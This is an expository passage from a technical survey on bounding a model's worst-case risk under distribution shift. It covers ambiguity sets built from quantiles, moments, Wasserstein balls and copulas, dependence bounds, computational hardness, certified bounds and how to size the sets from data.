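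Adding constraints to a Wasserstein ball can also remove some implausible distributions. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) notes that protecting against such distributions can make decisions needlessly expensive, and that several researchers have therefore added moment constraints to the ball. But this requires estimating the extra moments, and if an estimate is wrong, the constrained ball may exclude the deployment distribution even though the original ball contained it.

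### Fusing evidence from several sources

The constraints may also come from different sources, such as a hospital's own records and a summary from a larger hospital. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds one ambiguity set for each source and takes the worst case over their intersection. The sets can be of different kinds, such as an infinite-order Wasserstein ball for data with bounded measurement error and a total variation ball for data with a small share of outliers.

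The dual problem for the intersection divides the loss between the sets. The evaluator chooses one function per set so that the functions add up to at least the loss at every input. Summing each function's worst-case expectation over its own set gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss over the intersection. Under mild conditions, the smallest such bound equals the exact worst case.

The bound of 0.38 on the excess comes from a split of this kind. One part is the quadratic $0.0282(x-2.57)^2$, whose expectation is about 0.40 under every distribution in the moment set. The other part is the excess minus this quadratic, and its worst-case expectation over the quantile set is about −0.02.

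Finding the best split is hard in general. For order-2 Wasserstein balls, even deciding whether the balls share a distribution is NP-hard when the number of sources and the number of inputs can both grow. Exact formulations for finite samples need variables and constraints for every combination of one case from each source, which is a million combinations for three sources of 100 cases each.

The proposed approximation limits the functions to

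$$\lambda_k(x)=t_k\,\ell(x)+a_kx+A_kx^2,$$

written here for one input. The weights $t_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, while the $a_k$ and the $A_k$ each add up to 0. In the running example, this recovers the exact 0.38 if the quantile set receives the whole loss ($t=1$) and the moment set receives only the quadratic. A cruder method averages the worst-case risks of the separate sets. With equal weights it would give 0.55, which is worse than using the moment set alone.

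The approximation can return a finite bound even if no distribution meets all the constraints, because it detects a contradiction only if the means or second moments conflict. An evaluator who combines figures from different years or populations should therefore check separately that the figures are compatible.

In the paper's portfolio experiment, wherever the exact value could be computed, the approximation stayed within 14% of it as the number of sources varied and within 23% as the sample size varied. Averaging the separate worst cases gave a bound 33–51% above the exact value when the number of sources varied. With 20 sources, the approximation was about 52% below this averaged bound.

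A second experiment combined a moment set with a histogram set to train a neural network that predicts credit card defaults. The moments covered the numerical inputs and the label, and the histogram covered the categorical inputs and the label. Both were noisy summaries of records that the method was not given. The next table shows the percentage by which each network's loss on new records exceeded that of a network trained on the original records.

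| Hidden records | Both sets, approximated intersection | Average of the separate worst cases | Moments only | Histogram only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 56.3 | 44.7 | 57.1 |
| 6,000 | 18.4 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 35.2 |
| 18,000 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 24.1 | 8.1 |

With few records, the moment set did better than the histogram, but its results levelled off at around 25% because it placed no limits on the categorical inputs, which carry most of the predictive information. The intersection of the two sets did better than either alone at every sample size, so the user didn't need to know in advance which summary was more informative. These figures measure the quality of trained models rather than the tightness of a bound on a fixed model, so they are only indirect evidence for evaluation.

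### Ruling out implausible point masses

Intersecting quantile and moment sets still leaves worst-case distributions with large groups of identical inputs. Kuhn and colleagues recommend requiring each distribution to have a single peak, which excludes most of these worst cases.

A unimodal distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that each have one end at the peak, plus possibly a point mass at the peak. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe Popescu's result that, with $m$ moment constraints and a shape restriction of this kind, if a worst case exists, there is one that mixes at most $m+1$ such basic distributions. The uniform distributions replace the isolated points that make up the worst case when there is no shape restriction.

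In the running example, adding unimodality to the moment set leaves only the uniform distribution, because no other unimodal distribution between 0 and 10 with a mean of 5 has a variance as high as 25/3. The three bounds therefore fall to 5, 0.05 and 0.2.

This happens only because no unimodal distribution with the same mean and range is more spread out than the nominal one. Without the limits of 0 and 10, the mean, variance and unimodality bound the event's probability at 0.13, compared with 0.29 without unimodality. The worst distribution has 61% of its cases at 3.14 and spreads the rest evenly from there to 12.66. Unimodality rules out the concentration at 9.5 but still allows one at the peak, here 3.14.

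The evaluator can also choose a weaker restriction. *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) uses a version with a shape parameter $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increases, the restriction relaxes until only the moment constraints remain.

A density band excludes point masses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Confidence Bands for Probability Density Functions* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2019) sets a lower and an upper limit on the density at every input. The worst-case distribution starts from the lower limit and adds the remaining probability where the loss is highest, up to the upper limit. If the density in the running example may be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12, the worst distribution has density 0.12 above 5 and 0.08 below. The three bounds are 5.5, 0.06 and 0.24. This distribution is 0.5 away from the nominal one in order-1 distance,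 well outside the ball of radius 0.2. The band still gives much lower bounds on the event and the excess than the ball does, because probability can't concentrate at a single value.

For a single input, Chen and colleagues build one such band from constraints much like those of a quantile set. They sort the sample, divide it into groups and calculate limits on the probability between the group boundaries. They then assume that the density has a single peak at a known place, which turns these limits into limits on density. As the sample grows, the band converges to the true density. But the band cannot include a distribution with a point mass, such as account balances of which a fifth are exactly zero.

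Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, restrict only the tail, where data are scarce. They assume that beyond some threshold the density never rises, or that it is also convex, meaning that it never falls faster further out. Suppose that 10% of cases exceed 9, that the density at 9 is at least 0.05, and that it falls there by at most 0.025 per unit. If the density is convex, at least 5% of cases must lie between 9 and 11, so at most 5% can exceed 11, even if the input has no upper limit. Without the shape assumption, the bound would be 10%. An exponential tail with a density of 0.05 at 9, falling there by 0.025 per unit, would put 3.7% of cases above 11.

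Raising the threshold tightens the bound because fewer tails satisfy the constraints, but it also leaves fewer observations from which to estimate the density and slope. In the numerical examples, the bounds were correct more often than those from conventional extreme value theory, which fits a standard family of distributions to the tail, but were also more conservative.

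## Several inputs: dependence and the cost of computing the worst case

If each of two inputs exceeds its threshold in 10% of cases, both may exceed their thresholds together in 0% to 10% of cases, or in 1% if the inputs are independent. Separate quantiles for each input can't narrow this range, so the evaluator also has to decide what to assume about dependence. Adding inputs also makes the worst case harder to compute, because the number of combinations of their intervals grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

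### What separate quantiles leave open

The limits of 0% and 10% are examples of the Fréchet bounds. For $d$ events with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_d$, these bounds are

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j p_j-(d-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all occur})\ \le\ \min_j p_j,$$

$$\max_j p_j\ \le\ P(\text{at least one occurs})\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j p_j\Big).$$

The events can't all occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. The probability that at least one occurs is highest when the events overlap as little as possible.

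The ranges get very wide with many inputs. If each of 20 inputs exceeds its threshold in 10% of cases, the probability that all 20 do so together can be as high as 10%, compared with $10^{-20}$ under independence. The probability that at least one does so can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, compared with 88% under independence.

Côté and Wang (2026), in *The upper copula capacity*, study the largest probability that a region can have when the distribution of each input is known but their dependence is not. For a box, which restricts each input to an interval, this maximum is the probability of the least likely interval. For any convex region of two inputs, it is the smaller of the region's width and height, each measured as the share of cases it covers. Suppose a model fails when two inputs, each uniform from 0 to 10, differ by at most 0.1. These failures form a diagonal strip that spans the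 full range of both inputs, so the model could fail on every case. If the inputs were independent, it would fail on about 2% of cases.

The rule for convex regions doesn't extend to three inputs. If a model fails when three such inputs add up to 10 or less, the failure region again spans the full range of each input, but the worst-case failure probability is 2/3.

### Makarov's bounds for a sum

Many losses depend on a sum or an average of inputs. Andrey Kolmogorov asked how far the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its two terms are known. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, credit Makarov and Rüschendorf with independent solutions in 1982. The upper bound on the probability of a large sum is

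$$P(X_1+X_2\ge z)\ \le\ \min\Big\{1,\ \inf_{x_1+x_2=z}\big[P(X_1\ge x_1)+P(X_2\ge x_2)\big]\Big\}.$$

The bound holds because, for any split $z = x_1 + x_2$, the sum can reach $z$ only if at least one input reaches its part. The probability that the sum reaches $z$ is therefore at most the total of the two probabilities that each input reaches its part. Minimizing this total over all splits gives the bound.

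Suppose two inputs are each uniform from 0 to 10, and a model fails when their average is at least 9.5, meaning their sum is at least 19. Splitting 19 into 9 and 10 bounds the failure probability by $0.10+0=0.10$, or 10%. The worst distribution reaches this bound by pairing the top tenth of one input with the top tenth of the other in reverse order, such as 9 with 10 and 9.2 with 9.8, so that each pair adds up to exactly 19. Perfect positive dependence, where the two inputs always have the same rank, is not the worst case because the model would fail on only 5% of cases. Under independence it would fail on 0.5%.

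A small change in the failure event can make the bound unattainable. If the model fails only when the sum is strictly above 19, pairs that add up to 19 no longer count as failures. Other distributions come as close to 0.10 as desired, but none reaches it. Zhang and Richardson trace several errors in the later literature to confusion over this distinction, including bounds for discrete variables wrongly called the best possible.

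With 20 uniform inputs, the worst-case probability that their average reaches 9.5 is still 0.10, because the inputs can form ten pairs of the same kind. If the inputs are independent, the probability is about $4\times10^{-19}$.

### Limiting the dependence

A joint distribution consists of its marginals, which are the distributions of the individual inputs, and a copula, which describes how the inputs depend on each other. The copula is the joint distribution of the inputs' ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An evaluator can restrict it directly, or indirectly by constraining the covariances or the distance that cases may move. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure, defined as the average of two inputs being at least 9.5. Under the nominal distribution, the inputs are independent and uniform, and the probability of failure is 0.005.

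| Constraints | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Median 5 and 90% quantile 9 for each input | 0.20 |
| The same quantiles, inputs independent | 0.09 |
| Uniform marginals | 0.10 |
| Uniform marginals, correlation 0 | 0.10 |
| Means and variances | 0.29 |
| Means and variances, correlation 0 | 0.17 |
| Joint order-1 ball, both inputs share a radius of 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Order-1 ball of radius 0.2 around each marginal | 0.26 |

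Setting the correlation to zero lowers the bound when the evaluator knows only means and variances, but not when the marginals are known to be uniform. In the uniform case, the failures occupy only the top tenth of each input, so the other 90% of cases can be arranged to bring the overall correlation back to zero. The bound stays at 0.10 for any correlation between −0.46 and 0.998.

Joint risks can therefore be serious even when correlations are low. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each default with probability 1% and whose correlation is below 0.1. The worst-case 99.9% quantile of total losses was 50 times the value calculated by assuming that nobody had yet observed a once-in-a-thousand-years event.

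Fixing the copula is a much stronger restriction. With independent inputs and the same two quantiles for each, the bound falls from 0.20 to 0.09. This case is easy to calculate because the loss never decreases as either input increases, so each input can take its highest permitted distribution, with masses of 0.5 at 5, 0.4 at 9 and 0.1 at 10. Independence then gives $2\times0.4\times0.1+0.1^2=0.09$. For other losses, a fixed copula makes the search harder because the set is no longer convex. For example, the inputs are independent if every case is at (0, 0) or if every case is at (10, 10), but an equal mixture of these two distributions has perfectly dependent inputs. A stress test can also keep the copula by moving each input separately without changing the order of its values.

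Evaluators often know least about the dependence between inputs. Neufeld and Xiang (2022), in *Numerical method for approximately optimal solutions of two-stage distributionally robust optimization*, point out that estimating it requires records of all the inputs at the same times, while separate records are enough for the marginals. To allow for this uncertainty, Gao and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Dependence Structure*, let the copula vary within a Wasserstein distance of an estimated one. Sets in which only the dependence may vary don't account for uncertainty in the marginals. *Embedding Dependencies Between Wind Farms in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2021) notes that such sets suit portfolio management better than power systems, where forecasts of each farm's output are usually inaccurate.

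A joint Wasserstein ball limits changes in both the marginals and the dependence, because either change requires cases to move. In the table, the distance a case moves is the sum of the distances its two inputs move. Eckstein, Kupper and Pohl (2020), in *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks*, combine such a ball with exact marginals, so that only the dependence can change, and only by a limited amount. Gao and Kleywegt had already studied this combination in a follow-up paper. Limiting the dependence helps because, as Eckstein and colleagues note, bounds based on marginals alone have been too wide to be useful in real examples.

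*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Park and Xu, 2025) does the reverse, putting a Wasserstein ball around each marginal and leaving the dependence free. This suits evaluators whose inputs come from separate datasets that they can't link case by case, but the bound is high. In the running example it is 0.26, because the top quarter of each input can move up slightly and be paired to reach an average of 9.5.

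### A separate transport budget for each input

A joint ball allows the whole radius to be used on one input. If the model fails when the first input alone reaches 9.5, a joint radius of 0.2 allows a failure probability of up to 0.25. Giving each input its own radius of 0.1 lowers this bound to 0.19. For the failure event based on the average, both sets give a bound of 0.10, because the worst distribution can divide the movement equally between the inputs.

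*Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2025) studies sets of this kind, which it calls multi-transport hyperrectangles. One coupling moves the cases from the nominal distribution to the new one, with a separate limit on the average movement of each component, which can be a single input or a group of inputs. The method assumes that the components are independent in the true distribution, so it constructs the centre of the set by combining every recorded value of one component with every recorded value of the others. The components can have different numbers of records.

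The set can still contain distributions with dependent components, because the transport budgets limit the movement of cases but do not require the components to stay independent. With a budget of 0.2 for each input in the running example, the worst-case probability that the average reaches 9.5 is 0.15, compared with 0.26 for separate balls around the marginals, which don't limit the dependence.

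Chaouach and colleagues derive tractable problems for quadratic losses, piecewise linear losses, and the probability of regions with flat sides. However, the number of points in the ambiguity set's centre grows exponentially with the number of components, so fifty records of each of four components give 6.25 million points. Replacing groups of nearby points with single representatives reduces this number, but the budgets may then have to grow to cover the error this introduces. The smaller ambiguity set also helps only if the components are independent, which is doubtful for inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

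### A linear program over cells

With one input, quantiles divide the range into intervals. With several inputs, they divide the input space into boxes, or cells, each of which takes one interval from every input. Let $p_{jk}$ be the known mass of interval $k$ for input $j$. For a cell $c=(c_1,\dots,c_d)$, let $M_c$ be the largest loss in the cell, or its supremum, and let $q_c$ be the probability that the cell receives. The worst-case risk is

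$$\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_c q_cM_c\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{c:\,c_j=k}q_c=p_{jk}\quad\text{for every input }j\text{ and interval }k.$$

Two inputs with quantiles at 5 and 9 give nine cells, and an average of 9.5 is possible in three of them. In one, both inputs are between 9 and 10. In the other two, one input is between 5 and 9 and the other is between 9 and 10, which is enough because 9 and 10 average 9.5. Putting 10% of cases at (9, 10) and 10% at (10, 9) gives the bound of 0.20. All the quantile constraints hold if another 30% of cases lie in the middle cell and the remaining 50% in the lowest one.

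The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two quantiles per input give 243 cells for five inputs, 59,049 for ten and $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, for twenty. If finding the largest loss in a cell took a thousandth of a second, the twenty-input problem would need about 40 days before the linear program could start. Using all nine deciles on ten inputs gives 10 billion cells. In *Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure*, Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020) put the limit of general-purpose methods at about this size.

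The constraints grow much more slowly. Twenty inputs with three intervals each have only 60 constraints, of which 41 are independent, so there is always a worst case that uses at most 41 cells. The difficulty is in finding them. The dual problem has one unknown $s_{jk}$ for each interval of each input:

$$\min_s\ \sum_{j,k}p_{jk}s_{jk}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_j s_{j,c_j}\ge M_c\quad\text{for every cell }c.$$

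Each input now has its own staircase, and the sum of the staircases must be at least the loss everywhere. In the two-input example, staircases that equal 1 above 9 and 0 elsewhere meet this condition. Together they give $0.1+0.1=0.20$, which confirms the bound.

Column generation avoids listing all the cells. It starts with a few cells that can satisfy the quantile constraints, solves the linear program over those cells and obtains a staircase for each input. It then searches for the cell where the loss exceeds the sum of the steps by the most, adds that cell and repeats. The solution is optimal when the loss doesn't exceed the sum of the steps in any cell.

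The method can also stop early. The small program's value $L$ is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. If the loss exceeds the steps by at most $v$ in every cell, then $L+v$ is an upper bound, because raising every step of one input's staircase by $v$ covers the loss everywhere.

### Which losses are easy

The simplest case is an additive loss, which is a sum of one term for each input. The expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related, so the evaluator can calculate the worst case for each input separately and add the results. Twenty inputs then require 60 searches over single intervals instead of 3.5 billion over cells. For the average of 20 inputs with quantiles at 5 and 9, the worst-case expectation is 7.1, the same as for one input.

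The worst case is also easy to compute when the marginals are known and the loss is supermodular, meaning that raising one input adds at least as much loss when the other inputs are high as when they are low. In the worst distribution, all inputs therefore have the same rank in every outcome. Under quantile constraints, if the loss also never decreases as an input rises, the worst distribution has only three points, with all inputs at 5, all at 9 or all at 10. The worst-case expected excess of the inputs' average over 8 is therefore 0.60, however many inputs there are. Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst share of outcomes. Similarly, its highest possible value for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate expected shortfalls.

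Losses with local interactions can be manageable too. Suppose the loss has one term for inputs 1 and 2, another for inputs 2 and 3, and so on up to input 20. The evaluator can solve 19 separate problems with nine cells each, or 171 cells in total, and add the results. This works because any two-input distributions that agree on their shared inputs can be joined along a chain. *Worst-Case Expected Shortfall with Univariate and Bivariate Marginals* (Dhara, Das and Natarajan, 2017) uses the same property for trees, which are networks without loops, and lets experts specify the dependence of the linked pairs.

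When pairs of inputs form a loop, assumptions about each pair can contradict one another. Dhara and colleagues give an example with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any two of them can be made to differ every time, but all three pairs can't differ at once. If the loss is the number of pairs that differ, solving for each pair separately gives a bound of 3, but the true worst case is 2.

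### Why known marginals do not make the problem easy

Extending the last example to many inputs shows that computing the worst case can be NP-hard. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is the number of pairs from a given list whose two inputs differ. Every assignment of zeros and ones divides the inputs into two groups, and the loss is the number of listed pairs that the division separates. The evaluator can take an assignment that separates the most pairs and swap its zeros and ones to get a second assignment with the same loss. Using each with probability 1/2 makes every input 1 half the time, so the worst-case risk equals the largest number of pairs that any division can separate. Computing this number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

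The worst case can be hard to compute even when the loss is convex. In *Distributionally Robust Linear and Discrete Optimization with Marginals*, Chen, Ma and colleagues consider a loss that is the optimal value of a linear program whose coefficients are the random inputs. This loss is convex in the inputs and can be computed quickly for any single case, but its worst-case expectation over all distributions with given discrete marginals is NP-hard to compute. In their proof, each input is −1 or 1, and checking a dual solution requires finding the point in a polytope whose coordinates have the largest sum of absolute values, a known NP-hard problem.

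The same paper cites a similar result for sets with a fixed mean and covariance matrix, so replacing quantiles with moments does not avoid the difficulty in general. It also identifies linear programs for which the bound can be computed in polynomial time, including those for the largest flow through a network with random capacities and the waiting times in an appointment schedule.

Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020), in *Hardness results for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems*, show that solving the whole cell program is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as the search step in column generation, which finds the best cell after subtracting the steps. An efficient method for either problem would therefore give an efficient method for the other. The paper states its results for minimization, so the signs reverse for a worst-case loss. Supermodular losses are tractable, while submodular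 losses, in which a second extreme input adds less harm than the first, are in general NP-hard even to approximate. Many error rates are submodular, since a model that one unusual input has already caused to fail can't fail again on the same case.

These results concern the hardest instances, so a particular evaluation may be quick even if its loss belongs to a hard class. The evaluator can't rely on this, however.

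### The inner search for a neural network

For all three kinds of set, solving the dual problem requires a search over inputs. The search is for the largest loss in each cell with quantile sets, any point where the loss exceeds the quadratic with moment sets, and the best move from each test case with Wasserstein sets.

| | Quantile set | Moment set | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | One per cell | One per candidate quadratic | One per test case and price |
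| Region of each search | One cell | All possible inputs | All possible inputs |
| Concave loss | Convex problem in each cell | Convex problem if the quadratic is convex | Convex problem |
| Maximum of a few linear functions | Direct formula in each cell | Semidefinite program without range limits | Linear program for order 1 and suitable distances |
| General neural network | Not convex | Not convex | Not convex |

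Maximizing a concave loss over a cell is a convex problem. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a local search is enough. Convex losses are harder to maximize, because a convex loss reaches its maximum over a cell at one of the corners, and a cell with 20 inputs has about a million corners. If the loss never decreases when an input increases, it reaches its maximum at the corner where every input is largest.

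The Wasserstein search is more practical when there are many inputs, because the number of searches depends on the number of test cases, not the number of cells. With 10,000 test cases, each value of the penalty weight requires 10,000 searches, which can run in parallel. For small balls of order 2, the distance penalty also makes each search easier. If the loss has second derivatives of at most $\kappa$ in every direction and the penalty weight exceeds $\kappa/2$, the loss minus the penalty is concave and a local search finds the best move. A larger radius lowers the optimal weight and can remove this guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, because the resulting kinks have no bounded second derivative.

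The moment search checks one quadratic at a time. With 20 inputs, the quadratic has 231 coefficients, far fewer than the 3.5 billion cells. But confirming that it lies above a network's loss everywhere requires a global search over all 20 inputs. Writing the network as a collection of linear pieces helps only if there are few pieces. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, even the total waiting time and overtime in an appointment schedule for 12 customers can require 742,900 linear functions.

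### Lower estimates and certified bounds

A heuristic search can underestimate the worst-case risk with any of these ambiguity sets. A gradient search on a neural network may stop at a local peak and so find too small a loss for a cell or too weak a move for a test case. With moment sets, the search may miss a point where the loss rises above the quadratic, and the dual solution then appears valid but has too low a value.

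Suppose the model in the running example fails from 9.5 upwards and also in a band of width 0.01 near 7. With quantiles at 5 and 9, the true worst-case failure probability is 0.50, because all of the 0.4 probability between 5 and 9 can lie in the band. A search that tries 100 random inputs between 5 and 9 has a 78% chance of missing the band, in which case it would report a worst case of 0.10.

A lower bound on the worst-case failure rate can still show that a model is unsafe. If the tolerable rate is 5%, finding a distribution in the ambiguity set with a failure rate of 10% is enough, whether or not a worse one exists. If the search finds nothing above 5%, the model may be safe or the search may have missed a distribution that exceeds the limit, so certifying safety requires an upper bound on the worst-case rate.

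One way to obtain an upper bound is to follow ranges through the calculation instead of single values. Take the small network

$$g(x)=\max(0,x-4)-\max(0,x-6),$$

which rises from 0 to 2 between 4 and 6 and stays at 2 from there on. For inputs between 5 and 9, the first term lies between 1 and 5 and the second between 0 and 3. The difference is therefore at most 5. This bound is valid but well above the true maximum of 2, because it combines the highest first term with the lowest second term, which occur at different inputs. Dividing the interval into smaller parts reduces the error. With parts of width 0.1, the bound is 2.1. The number of parts needed for a given accuracy can again grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

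Some methods compute both an upper and a lower bound on the worst case. Neufeld and Xiang get the upper bound by replacing exact marginals with a finite number of linear constraints, which enlarges the ambiguity set. They get the lower bound by then constructing a distribution with the exact marginals. The error in either bound is at most the gap between them, which the user can make as small as desired by using more computation. Their method covers decisions whose later costs come from a linear program and does not apply to arbitrary neural networks.

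The method of Eckstein and colleagues applies to more losses but gives no such guarantee. It uses neural networks to represent the unknown functions in the dual problem and penalizes violations of the dual constraint instead of forbidding them. The violations can lower the result, while the limited flexibility of the networks can raise it, so the result may lie on either side of the true worst case. A linear program gives the exact answer when the loss is the maximum of a few linear functions, the reference is a finite sample, and the transport cost is a sum over inputs. Eckstein and colleagues warn that this program quickly becomes too large as the number of inputs grows.

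### An exact method for more general losses

Bertsimas and colleagues extend exact computation of the worst case to ambiguity sets that constrain both moments and the probabilities of chosen regions. Their algorithm solves the dual problem for a short list of possible inputs, then searches for an input that violates the dual constraint. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and repeats both steps.

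The algorithm searches for the largest violation by computing upper and lower limits on it. Products of unknowns make the search nonconvex, so the algorithm first replaces each product with a new variable and keeps only convex conditions that the true products must satisfy. Solving this relaxed problem gives the upper limit, and checking actual inputs suggested by its solution gives the lower limit. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the algorithm splits the region and recomputes the limits on each part. Unlike a gradient search, it can therefore confirm when it has found the worst input to the required accuracy.

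For concave losses, the problem can be written as a single convex program. If the set also fixes the mean and allows every case to lie there, the worst case is the loss at the mean. Convex losses need the repeated search. For more general losses, which are sums of concave functions multiplied by linear ones, the algorithm may have to divide regions into convex parts before searching.

The appointment scheduling experiments also optimized the schedule. With bounds on each service time's mean and variance, the running time rose from 23 seconds for eight customers to 69 minutes for twenty. An older approximation was almost exact for these sets. When the set also limited cross moments, with a correlation coefficient of zero, the approximation was 3–7% too high. With coefficients between 0 and 1, the exact values were up to 1.5% above the published upper bounds, which should be impossible. Bertsimas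 and colleagues suspect that the older figures were numerically inaccurate, which could make a bound fail even if it is valid in theory.

The method can use information about several inputs together. In one of the two test problems, the best schedule had a worst-case cost of 661 when only the ranges were known. Requiring the total service time to stay below a threshold with probability at least 90% reduced this cost to 610. Requiring the total to stay below the threshold in every case would have reduced it to 584.

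However, the method requires any two regions to be nested or disjoint. Quantiles of different inputs violate this condition, because the region where the first input is at most 5 overlaps the region where the second is at most 5 without either containing the other. The cell program is therefore still needed when every input has its own quantiles. The method's relaxations also grow quadratically with the number of uncertain inputs. The experiments tested only schedules and investment portfolios, which are much simpler than deep networks.

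## Setting the size of a set and explaining it

An ambiguity set has to be large enough to cover two gaps. The test data differ by chance from the source distribution they were sampled from, and the deployment distribution may also differ from the source distribution. More test data shrink the first gap but not the second.

### Sampling error and the shift still to come

If the sample is within Wasserstein distance $s$ of the source distribution and the deployment distribution is within $t$ of the source, then the deployment distribution is within $s+t$ of the sample. Level bands and value bands add in the same way. If the bounds $s$ and $t$ each hold with probability 97.5%, both hold with probability at least 95%.

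Statistical guarantees usually cover only $s$. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that some robust methods assume no shift and use a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Such a set gives no guarantee at a new hospital. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses one radius for both gaps, and its guarantee under shift holds only if the new distribution lies inside the ball. Source data alone can't show whether it does. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the radius as a judgement about the largest plausible departure.

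### Sampling margins for quantiles and moments

An evaluator can put a margin around a quantile by counting cases. In a sample of 1,000, the number of cases at or below the true 90% quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 900 and standard deviation 9.5. The true quantile therefore has about a 96% probability of lying between the 881st and 920th smallest values. In the running example, these values are typically about 8.8 and 9.2. The calculation requires independent cases but no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

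The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all quantiles at once. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the distribution function of $n$ independent cases is nowhere further from the true one than

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, $\eta$ is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points in level. If the sample in the running example looked exactly uniform, this band would give bounds of 5.42 on the mean, 0.09 on the event and 0.29 on the excess over 8. The margin grows slowly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, each band needs a margin of 5.8 points for all 20 to be valid together with 95% confidence.

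In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) build sets from both kinds of margin. Their band comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the same largest gap between distribution functions. In simulations, this band generally did at least as well as bands based on four other tests.

Setting an upper limit on a high quantile takes many cases. With 1,000 cases, the largest recorded value has only a 63% chance of exceeding the true 99.9% quantile, so it can't serve as a 95% upper confidence limit. It can serve as one only for quantiles up to about the 99.7% level. The band sets no upper limit on quantiles above the 95.7% level. Above these levels, an evaluator has to assume a range for the input, as Bertsimas and colleagues do.

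Moment estimates depend more heavily on such assumptions. The table compares 95% margins for 1,000 cases from the running example.

| Quantity | Margin | Assumption besides independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| All quantiles together | 4.3 points in level, or 0.43 in value | None for the margin in level |
| Mean | 0.43 | Inputs between 0 and 10 |
| Mean | 0.18 | Finite variance and a good normal approximation |
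| Variance | 0.46 | Finite fourth moment and a good normal approximation |

Without a limit on the range or the tail, a sample can't guarantee any upper limit on the mean. Suppose one case in 100,000 has the value 100 million. These cases add 1,000 to the mean and hardly affect the median, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them.

Bertsimas and colleagues also propose a set based on the mean and on separate measures of spread above and below it. They assume bounded inputs and calculate approximate margins with the bootstrap. Delage and Ye limit the mean and the average squared distance from it. Setting the two constants in their conditions from data also requires an assumption about the tails.

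### Wasserstein radii with many inputs

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius for which the order-1 ball contains the source distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$. For $d$ inputs, with $d\ne2$, and a large enough sample, it is

$$r=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how fast the tail falls. The result requires tails that thin exponentially, which bounded inputs always have. With one input, halving this radius takes four times as many cases. With more than two inputs, it takes $2^d$ times as many, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, or about a million times as many for 20 inputs. They add that no general method can improve much on this rate.

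A sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. For example, a model might have 20 independent inputs, each uniform from 0 to 10, with the distance between two cases measured by the largest difference in any one input. The points within distance 3 of a given case fill at most $0.6^{20}$ of the space, so 1,000 cases cover less than 4% of it, and more than 96% of new cases are at least 3 away from every recorded case. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and its source is at least 3.4, and with a million cases it is still at least 2.4. A ball around the 1,000-case sample therefore needs a radius of at least 3.4 to include the source. That radius already lets the mean of any one input rise from 5 to 8.4, before the evaluator has allowed for any shift.

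Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider their formula too conservative in practice, even with few inputs, because its constants are larger than necessary, it doesn't use the particular data, and the resulting bound can be valid even if the ball doesn't contain the source distribution. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation. These methods give smaller sets but can fall short of their target. Guo (2026) tested them in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* on 25,000 simulated inventory problems with samples of 20 to 500. A bootstrap radius set for 95% coverage covered the source distribution in 91% of the problems. A fixed radius four times as large covered it in 99%.

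### Ways around the slow rate

If the model is linear, only one combination of the inputs affects the loss, and the evaluator can measure distances along that combination. Kuhn and colleagues report that the radius then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, regardless of the number of inputs. For models that depend on $k$ combinations, with $k$ greater than 2, the exponent is $1/k$ instead of $1/d$.

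Independence between inputs also helps. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, split the inputs into independent groups and build a ball for each. The rate at which the set shrinks with more data then depends on the size of the largest group. The confidence levels multiply, so with 20 independent inputs, each ball needs about 99.7% confidence to give 95% overall. Their examples are networks and teams of robots in which separate disturbances affect each part.

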